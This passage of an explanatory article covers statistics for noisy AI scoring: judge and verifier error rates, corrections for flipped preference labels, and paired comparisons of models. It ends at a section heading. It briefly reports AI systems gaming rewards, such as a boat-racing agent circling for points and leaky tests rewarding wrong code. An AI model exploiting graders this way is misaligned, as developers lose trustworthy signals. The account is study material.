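# Scoring AI behaviour with noisy rewards and imperfect judges

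## What is scored, who scores it, and how scores go wrong

Developers score the output of AI systems at nearly every stage of their work. They use the scores to guide training, to pick one answer out of several, and to judge which of two models looks better. The scores come from people, from models that imitate people's preferences, from language models used as judges, and from automatic checks, and all of these make mistakes. Statistical methods for noisy scores help developers describe the mistakes, estimate how common they are, correct for them, and decide how far to trust a comparison afterwards. Many of these methods come from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to estimate how common a disease is from a test that is sometimes wrong.

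The candidate is whatever is being scored, which can be a single answer, a model in the middle of training, or a finished model. The grader is whatever assigns the score.

### Two answers, four graders

Suppose a small coding task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Answer A sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number, with three paragraphs of explanation. Answer B removes duplicates before doing the same, and has only a one-line comment. Answer A is wrong because it returns 5 for the list 3, 5, 5, when it should return 3.

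Much of the field uses people's choices between two answers as its standard, but these choices are slow and expensive to collect and often inconsistent. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of code answers and a developer's choice between each pair. When other annotators looked at small samples of 30 pairs, their majority choice matched the developer's on 83% of autocompletion pairs, 70% of chat answers and 67% of requested edits. Experts are inconsistent too. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 47 human-written code changes without knowing where the changes came from. Their projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers approved 68%.

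Nobody can read the millions of answers that a training run produces, so AI developers train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The model scores each answer, and the scores can be used in training or to choose the best of many answers. It might score a fuller answer higher simply because fuller explanations tended to win in the comparisons it was trained on. Mittal and colleagues tested two small reward models. The one that did better on autocompletion agreed with developers on 61% of autocompletion pairs but only 46% of pairs of requested edits, slightly worse than chance.

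A judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare other models' answers. It needs no special training, and developers use it heavily to compare models on questions without an answer key. Mittal and colleagues found that in chat-based coding, judges favoured longer explanations while developers favoured shorter ones. The order of the answers can also change a judge's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers on 56% of all autocompletion pairs, but on 68% of those where it chose the same answer after the two were swapped. Judges can also grade one program at a time. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 1,400 programs, half of them correct, and asked whether each met its description. The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more mistakes when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

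The last grader is a verifier, here a set of unit tests, which runs the code on fixed inputs and returns pass or fail. If the set has three lists and none repeats its largest number, both answers pass. Real test sets can be this small. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks, averages 3.1 tests per task, against 105.4 in an extended version. Tests can also fail correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors in programming-contest problems to two sources. Tests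 that cover too few cases let wrong programs pass, and test inputs that break the problem's own rules can make wrong programs pass or correct ones fail.

So the person may pick B while the reward model and the judge pick A and the tests show a tie. Which result a developer relies on can matter a good deal. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that judges' scores feed directly into decisions about which models to release.

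### Scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for what it does, and its policy is its current way of choosing what to do. When the system is a language model, it writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with the adjusted model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, an answer is high-scoring if its score is above the average for answers to the same question. The algorithm uses only the grader's score, not the answer's real quality, so a mistaken score changes the model just as a correct one would.

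In an early formal treatment of this problem, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues distinguished the true reward from the reward the learner observes. In one of their examples, a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by circling a lagoon and lost every race. They proved that no learner can recover the true reward without some assumption about what the corruption can look like.

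### True scores, observed scores and error rates

The true score is what the candidate deserves by the intended standard, and the observed score is what the grader gave it. Stating a grader's error rate therefore requires choosing the standard first. METR found that maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some of the objections were to style, and others were to code that did not work. Passing a change that has only stylistic faults is correct if the standard is "fixes the reported issue", but an error if the standard is "fit to merge".

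The error in a score is the difference between the observed score and the true score. Bias is the average error, and variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that average. A grader that adds five points to every answer has a bias of 5 and a variance of 0. One that adds or subtracts ten points on a coin toss has a bias of 0 and a variance of 100. Averaging *n* independent grades divides the variance by *n* but does not change the bias. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) likewise notes that running more tasks reduces sampling noise but does not remove a judge's systematic distortion.

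For pass-or-fail grades, two numbers describe the errors. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of good answers that it rejects. Youden's J combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts bad answers as readily as good ones. Below 0, the grader is misleading because it accepts bad answers more readily than good ones.

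Collot and colleagues give the counts for a judge that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses. Counting a response without a violation as good, they come to:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good responses | 784 | 133 | 917 |
| Bad responses | 20 | 63 | 83 |

The FPR is 20/83, or 0.24. The FNR is 133/917, or 0.15, and J is 0.61. A second judge, on a set with the same mix, accepted 36 of the 83 bad responses and rejected only 69 of the 917 good ones, which gives an FPR of 0.43, an FNR of 0.08 and a J of 0.49. Plain accuracy ranks the second judge higher, at 90% against 85%, because good responses outnumber bad ones eleven to one. A judge that accepted everything would be 92% accurate and have a J of 0. Collot and colleagues prefer J because, if a judge has the same error rates on two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied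 by J. J also determines how stable a corrected score is, and whether training on randomly wrong pass-or-fail rewards moves in the right direction.

Verifiers make errors, as other graders do. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checked the tests in CodeContests, a standard collection of programming-contest problems, against programs whose correctness was known. On ordinary problems, the tests accepted 99% of correct programs but 24% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.75. On problems that need custom checking rules, the tests rejected 15% of correct programs, and J fell to 0.62.

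### Random and systematic error

A tired teacher marking short exam answers will occasionally mark a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. These errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Another teacher gives credit to wrong answers in neat handwriting. This error is systematic because it depends on the handwriting as well as whether the answer is correct, and it will happen again if the same teacher marks the same paper tomorrow.

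Random error in this sense can still produce bias. The judge in the table accepted 804 of 1,000 responses, although 917 were good. Even if all its mistakes were random, its acceptance rate would be about 11 points too low, and a larger sample would not fix that. But when mistakes are random, two error rates describe the grader completely, and simple algebra can correct their average effect. The errors of the teacher influenced by neat handwriting can't be corrected this way unless someone knows that handwriting affects the grades and which papers are neat.

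The three tests for Answer A make a systematic error of this kind, because they accept that wrong program every time a model submits it. Zhang contrasts such errors with those in studies that imitate a faulty verifier by randomly deciding, on each attempt, whether to swap pass and fail. Random swaps tend to average out over training, whereas a gap in the tests keeps rewarding the same wrong program.

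### Four assumptions

The standard corrections treat a grader as a measuring instrument. They assume that its error rates are known, constant over time and the same for every candidate, and that its errors are independent of one another. Whether judges can be treated this way is unsettled. Keller, Steed and Bergman list the validation of judges among the field's open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

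A judge's error rates can be estimated with a calibration set, a small sample graded both by the judge and by a trusted standard. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with human labels. But the trusted standard is usually people, who are inconsistent in the ways described above, and the estimate also depends on what goes into the sample. For example, two audits of SWE-bench Verified could give readers very different ideas of the benchmark's false-negative rate. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve reliably, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59%. METR had maintainers look at failed changes on 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI looked where flaws were likely and counted flawed problems rather than wrongly rejected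 answers.

A learned grader can change whenever its developer retrains it or rewords its instructions, and Jin and Chen's results suggest that rewording alone can shift its error rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, let the error rates vary over time in their model of training and note that they may drift as the policy and its grader change together. Improving models can also expose existing faults, because an overly strict test can't wrongly reject a correct answer until a model writes one. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation to use it.

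The third assumption, that the error rates are the same for every candidate, looks the most fragile. A judge reads the whole answer, including its style, so its errors can depend on which model wrote it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge, Gemma 4 31B, grade two models on exam questions. Its J was similar for the two models in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67) but not in biology (0.18 and 0.53). A judge from another company showed a similar gap in biology. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for agents, which are models that work through many steps. A judge's error rates can depend on the record of steps it reads, so rates measured on one agent do not in general carry over to another. Unit tests can also have different error rates for different candidates. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that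 OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on remembered release notes to supply a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not. A model without that memory could write an equally good fix and fail. Training makes the problem worse because it moves a policy towards whatever the grader scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

Second opinions are most useful when they are independent. If three judges each err on 20% of items, independently, their majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. Language models, however, learn from overlapping text and often receive the same instructions, so they may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by one automatic grader and compared them with the verdicts of three language-model judges on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 218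 repeated the error, against about 121 expected. Human raters had themselves disagreed on 67 of the 84 items, so some of these "errors" may reflect doubtful labels rather than mistakes the judges share. Either way, a majority vote could overturn the grader on at most 17 of the 84 items, because each reversal needs two dissenting verdicts and there were only 34.

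## Learning a reward score from people's comparisons when some labels are wrong

A reward model learns from labels that each record which of two answers a person preferred. People often disagree about the same pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters who produced the training labels for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every pair had a right answer and raters made mistakes independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater was wrong on about 16% of pairs.

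Agreement has not risen much since then, and it depends heavily on what people compare. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4%. They agreed more on law and science than on arts and daily life. Agreement was close to 80% on the 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), but only 57.6% on the emotional conversations in *AttuneBench* (2026).

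Raters disagree for at least three reasons. Some choices are slips, such as misclicks or misreadings, that the rater would take back on a second look. Some are close calls between answers that the rater finds about equally good. Others reflect different values, where two raters would repeat and defend opposite choices.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, which suggests that some disagreements come from close calls. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%, so many of the original disagreements were probably slips or oversights, although discussion can also make people conform. Asking the same person twice removes the effect of differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after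 three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 58.6% where they had first called an answer only "slightly better". If differences in stable values caused most disagreement, people should agree with themselves far more often than strangers agree with each other. These participants did not, though a sample of ten is weak evidence.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same instability in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100, rather than choices between two answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgements.) In one dataset, PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the same routine reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no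 real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. The less consistent raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower, on average, than the more consistent ones. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of requests, so this inconsistency does not simply average out. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because a person who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

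### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each answer a positive strength *u*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the total:

P(A preferred) = *u*(A) / (*u*(A) + *u*(B))

The odds in favour of A are therefore *u*(A)/*u*(B). If an answer's score *r* is the natural logarithm of its strength, the logarithm of the odds is the score gap, *r*(A) − *r*(B). Solving for the probability gives the logistic function of the gap:

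P(A preferred) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*g*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2.20 means 90%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, because only the gaps matter.

To train the reward model, developers choose scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing −ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)), summed over all labels. A label's influence on the scores is 1 minus the probability that the reward model gives it, so a label with a predicted probability of 90% has an influence of 0.1, and one at 10% has an influence of 0.9. Surprising labels therefore have the most influence, which is useful when they are right and harmful when they are wrong. If people's choices really follow the Bradley–Terry model, this procedure recovers the true gaps between scores as data accumulate.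 *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces this result to a long line of proofs.

Reward models have far less data per item than sports leagues do. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 for each chatbot. A typical answer in a reward model's training data appears in only one comparison, so the model has to predict the answer's score from its text, using what it has learned from similar answers.

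The Bradley–Terry model already contains noise, because it gives the lower-scoring answer some chance of winning at any gap in scores. That chance is highest when the scores are close. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from the model favoured the lower-scoring answer in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons, even though the simulation included no misclicks. Without any labelling mistakes, a dataset could therefore have as many labels favouring the worse answer as the 20% to 40% commonly estimated to be corrupt in public preference datasets.

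### What flips do to the scores

Suppose now that something else, such as carelessness, reverses the recorded choice with probability *e*, whichever answer is better. Let *p* be the true rate at which raters prefer A. The data show a preference for A either when a rater preferred A and the label survived, or when a rater preferred B and the label flipped. The observed rate *q* is

*q* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

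The factor 1 − 2*e* is Youden's J for a grader whose false-positive and false-negative rates both equal *e*. If raters truly prefer A 90% of the time and 10% of labels flip, the observed rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 82%. A Bradley–Terry fit that ignores flips then gives a score gap of 1.52 instead of 2.20. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, again with *e* = 10%.

| True preference for A | True gap | Observed preference | Fitted gap |
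|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 70.0% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82.0% | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 |

As long as *e* is below 50%, the better answer still gets the higher score. Sun and colleagues argue that a correct order is enough for picking the best of several answers. But the fitted gaps shrink unevenly. The smallest in the table loses about a fifth of its size and the largest more than half. The sizes of the gaps also matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, because the algorithm weighs gains in score against distance from that point.

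### Why the flip rate is hard to find

An observed rate of 82% fits a 90% preference with 10% of labels flipped, an 82% preference with none flipped, and a unanimous preference with 18% flipped equally well. Collecting more labels on this pair can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same data.

Asking the same people again exposes stable disagreements, because each person repeats their own choice, but it can't separate slips from close calls. Both vary from one rating to the next, so more repeats only measure the 82% more precisely. Knowing who gave each rating shows which raters disagree with the others unusually often, and so are less reliable than the rest, but it doesn't reveal an error rate that everyone shares. The data would also look the same if all the preferences were reversed and raters were wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, so every method has to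 assume that raters are right more often than not.

Linked comparisons carry more information. Suppose raters truly prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time each. If 10% of the labels are then flipped, each fitted gap is 1.52, and the two add up to a predicted 95% preference for A over C. The true gap between A and C is 4.39, which produces an observed rate of only 89% after flips. This shortfall reveals the flips only if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because a mixture of people with different tastes can cause a similar mismatch.

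The most direct way to estimate *e* is to check raters' labels on pairs whose right label is beyond doubt. If raters mislabel 10 of 100 such pairs, *e* is about 10%, give or take 3 points. *RoLNiP* (2023) uses the same idea in a related problem, where raters label two items as similar or dissimilar. To estimate the flip rates, it needs at least one similar pair and one dissimilar pair whose true labels are effectively certain. This approach can underestimate *e* if people make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs than on difficult ones.

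### Correcting for a known flip rate

Researchers developed many of the remedies for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It appeared in May 2023, when, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models. DPO starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. If π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of writing answer *y*, the best policy has

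π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Turning this around gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Two answers to the same question share the same *Z*, so it cancels from their score gap. The gap then depends only on how much more likely each answer has become since the start of training. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the language model directly.

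Conservative DPO (cDPO), proposed in 2023, assumes a flip rate *e* and softens each label by giving the recorded winner a weight of 1 − *e* and the recorded loser a weight of *e*. This keeps the model from becoming extremely confident in any single label, but it does not undo the flips. In the example above, it lowers the observed 82% to 75.6% and the fitted gap to 1.13, which is even further from 2.20.

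Robust DPO (rDPO), from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the expected effect of the flips instead. The recorded choice gets a weight of (1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*) and the opposite choice gets −*e*/(1 − 2*e*). At a flip rate *e* of 10%, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125, and the average recovers exactly 90% and a gap of 2.20. (Similar algebra corrects pass-or-fail rewards.) The correction also increases variance. At a flip rate of 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so each label causes much larger swings in the loss. In the paper's experiments, rDPO did better than both DPO and cDPO on film reviews and on dialogue data from Anthropic.

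Later tests have been less favourable. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) used both losses to train reward models on data with randomly flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, average accuracy was 67.8% without a correction, 69.9% with the cDPO loss and 70.0% with the rDPO loss. With 40% flipped, accuracy was lower with either correction (61.9% with cDPO and 62.3% with rDPO) than without one (63.4%). One likely reason is that some of the original labels were already wrong. If 20% were wrong at random, flipping 40% of all labels would bring the total error rate to 44%, at which the rDPO weights are nearly 5 and −4.

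### Estimating which labels are wrong

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can try to estimate it during training. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater a reliability η, the chance that the rater's label is correct. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden facts and refitting a model to those estimates. Dawid and Skene applied this procedure to observers' error rates in 1979.

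The first step estimates the probability *w* that each label is correct. If the language model being trained gives the recorded choice a probability of *p*, Bayes' rule gives

*w* = *p*η / (*p*η + (1 − *p*)(1 − η))

For a rater with 90% reliability, *w* is 0.90 if the model gives both choices in a pair an equal chance, 0.50 if it gives the recorded choice a 10% chance, and 0.16 if it gives that choice a 2% chance. In the second step, the language model trains on both choices, with weight *w* on the recorded one and 1 − *w* on the opposite one. The label with a 2% chance then has a pull of 0.14, compared with 0.98 in ordinary training. Each rater's reliability becomes the average *w* of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

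Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with four training losses and two open models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language-model judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. RE-PO beat the uncorrected version in all eight cases, though softened labels did better still in two. With DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Robust DPO scored below plain DPO on both models. Much of RE-PO's largest gain, the seven points on Mistral, depended on starting its reliability estimate at 90%. Starting at 99%, 75% or 55% gave gains of between two and three points. The researchers compared these starting values on the same benchmark, so the seven-point gain is probably an overestimate.

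These training data did not identify raters, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one person. A more realistic test used MultiPref, which has 227 identified raters. The gains there were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

Cao and colleagues also proved that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. This is a strong condition, because training is meant to learn those probabilities. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause RE-PO to assign high confidence to the wrong labels. But in controlled tests with known amounts of added random noise, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities.

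Another approach treats wrong labels as rare outliers. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) allow a separate adjustment to the score gap of each comparison, with a penalty of λ per unit of adjustment. Most adjustments stay at zero. When a label is very surprising, adjusting its gap adds less to the total loss than changing the scores to fit it, and the label's pull on the scores cannot exceed λ. The researchers proved that this method recovers the true scores if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. A constant flip rate breaks that condition, because the number of wrong labels then grows in proportion to the total. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a related but cruder method, which drops a fixed share of the worst-fitting comparisons.

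Zhang and colleagues filter labels with two reward models. Each selects training pairs for the other, favouring those where its own scores clearly agree with the label. With 40% of labels flipped at random, this reached 68.2% accuracy, almost five points above training without a filter. All of these methods identify wrong labels by how badly they fit what a model has learned so far, so they can also mistake correct labels on unusual or difficult pairs for wrong ones.

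### When the chance of a flip depends on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which gives each pair of answers its own flip rate. It uses the same equation as RE-PO, *q* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, but RE-PO gives each rater an error rate, whereas FA-DPO predicts the rate from features of the two answers. A small logistic model makes this prediction from the answers' lengths, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the gap between their implicit scores. Training first warms up the logistic model and then alternates between updating it and updating the language model. If the estimated flip rate is 50%, the label has no effect, and above 50% it pushes the language model towards the answer labelled worse.

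Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping labels according to a randomly chosen logistic model of such features. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, a small model picked the better answer in 51.9% of clean test pairs when trained with DPO, 47.7% with robust DPO and 70.8% with FA-DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 65.0%, 64.0% and 78.9%. Robust DPO, which corrects for a single flip rate, evidently does little against errors that follow a pattern.

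But the simulation suited FA-DPO, because one logistic model produced the flips and another estimated them. The second model used only the length features, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Nobody knows whether real raters' mistakes also follow a logistic model. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate in generated answers was almost the same as DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%).

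The identification problem also appears in the theory. Xu and colleagues proved that FA-DPO learns the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and the right flip rates if the preferences are accurate. Neither proof covers the usual situation, where both are unknown. For example, if raters choose the shorter answer when the other is very long, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether they disliked the long answer or failed to read it.

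### How much damage the errors do

Random flips mostly increase the amount of data needed. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) studied ordinary training, without any correction, under two kinds of noise: either every label flips with the same probability, or raters become less certain, as if all the score gaps had shrunk. They proved that the trained model's error on new pairs stays close to zero at any flip rate below 50%, provided there are enough data and the preferred and rejected cases are well separated in the model's internal representation. When separation is poor, the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the flip rate. By that formula, a 40% flip rate requires 16 times as many labels as a 10% rate.

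Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained Llama models to recognize statements that express a given attitude, such as a willingness to remove safety precautions, and flipped up to half the labels. The models represented positive and negative statements very differently for one attitude and less differently for another. Accuracy began to fall with far fewer flipped labels for the second attitude.

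Im and Li expect their bound to hold when flip rates vary between pairs, with the average rate in place of *e*. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) suggests that the average can be a poor guide. The researchers trained simulated robots from comparisons of short stretches of movement. A script labelled each pair by true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or on pairs with particular features. They used RIME, a learning method that discards or reverses labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions. The table shows the average final reward with 30% of labels flipped (higher is better).

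| Which labels flip | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs that differ in the force of the movements | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores about equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs chosen by a mix of force and close scores | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Patterned flips did more damage than random ones in seven of the nine comparisons and less in the other two, but results varied widely between runs (standard deviations ranged from 50 to about 200). At a 40% flip rate, flips on closely scored pairs stopped the HalfCheetah from learning, with a reward of 2 compared with 309 under random flips. RIME looks for labels that contradict the reward model's confident predictions, so it has little basis for detecting errors on pairs where the model is unsure.

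Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. At least one of the three did better than RIME in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the other three would still beat RIME 75% of the time, so RIME clearly lost its advantage only on HalfCheetah.

Patterned errors can also do less harm than random ones. When a small vision-language model acted as the teacher in a pole-balancing task, 46% of its labels were wrong, yet the learner did far better than with random flips at the same rate (a reward of −201 against −2,237). Most of the wrong labels involved nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm. With a larger teacher, only 7% of the labels were wrong, but the learner did worse than with random flips (−158 against −22), though this was a single run. The error rate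 alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much wrong labels will harm a reward model.

### One score for people who want different things

Even perfect labels can mislead if people want different things. Suppose 60% of users always prefer brief answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. A Bradley–Terry fit gives brief answers an advantage of 0.41, the same as if every user chose the brief answer 60% of the time. A policy that maximizes this score will write briefly for everyone, so 40% of users will always get the answer they like less. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. RE-PO could make matters worse, because it assumes one true preference for each pair and would tend to treat the consistent minority as unreliable.

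Ghafouri and colleagues object to the single score because it discards this information, but they also warn against treating every disagreement as a difference in values. Two raters with the same values may read "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Asking them again would not reveal the problem, since each would answer consistently, so the remedy is a clearer question. Labels from raters who had no preference should get less weight or none, and when people really want different things, the model should be able to represent more than one preference.

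*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits several score scales to the preferences of language models. In simulations, the method usually recovered the scales that had generated the data, but it failed when noise dominated or when there were many similar scales. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a mixture of two groups can be recovered, apart from exceptional cases, when there are at least five items and data on every pair of them. But in the data used to train reward models, each answer usually appears in only one comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice, so the data offer little help in distinguishing a minority with stable views from one that labels carelessly.

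## Comparing two models on a limited number of questions

Suppose model A answers 70% of 500 test questions correctly, model B answers 73%, and the grader never makes a mistake. B may still not be the better model. The 500 questions are only a sample of those the test could have included, and that sample may happen to favour B. Language models also generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Luck matters more when questions come in related groups, because a model that misreads one passage can fail every question about it.

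### The standard error of a difference

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an endless supply of similar questions would give. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* unrelated questions correctly, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives 2.05 points for A and 1.99 for B. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent and the squares of the standard errors would add up:

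SE(B − A) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = 2.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of tests. Here it runs from −2.6 to +8.6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small lead for A to a large lead for B.

When both models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores, and this shared luck cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting the two scores on each question and computing the standard error from those differences. If the models' scores have a correlation of *r* across questions, the result is

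SE(B − A) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* SE(A) SE(B))

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the interval to between −1.0 and +7.0. It still includes zero. These are the counts behind such a result:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A right | 306 | 44 | 350 |
| A wrong | 59 | 91 | 150 |

Only the 103 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong can show which model is better. B answered 59 of these correctly and A answered the other 44. A fair coin tossed 103 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

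A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, as expected when the correlation is 0.5. A published gap between two models is therefore probably not clear if it is smaller than twice one model's standard error.

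### How many questions a comparison needs

A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. A difference of 1.96 standard errors would reach the usual significance threshold only about half the time, and the other 0.84 raises that chance to 80%. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 standard errors is 5.7 points. Detecting a true difference of 3 points would take about 1,780 questions with pairing and 3,550 without.

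In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that answers have no randomness. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but at the stated correlation of 0.5 it should be 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough. Right-or-wrong scores from single answers are noisier, so they require more questions.

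Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the 2.8 standard to two public leaderboards. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs missed the standard. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten missed it. Two models that miss the standard may still differ, but a test with that many questions would often fail to detect a gap that small.

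Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in planning a test. Three common sample-size tools report the size needed for each of two separate groups. Multiplying that size by 1 − *r* to allow for pairing gives about half the right answer. For models at 65% and 60% with a correlation *r* of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions when the comparison needs 1,028.

### Asking each question more than once

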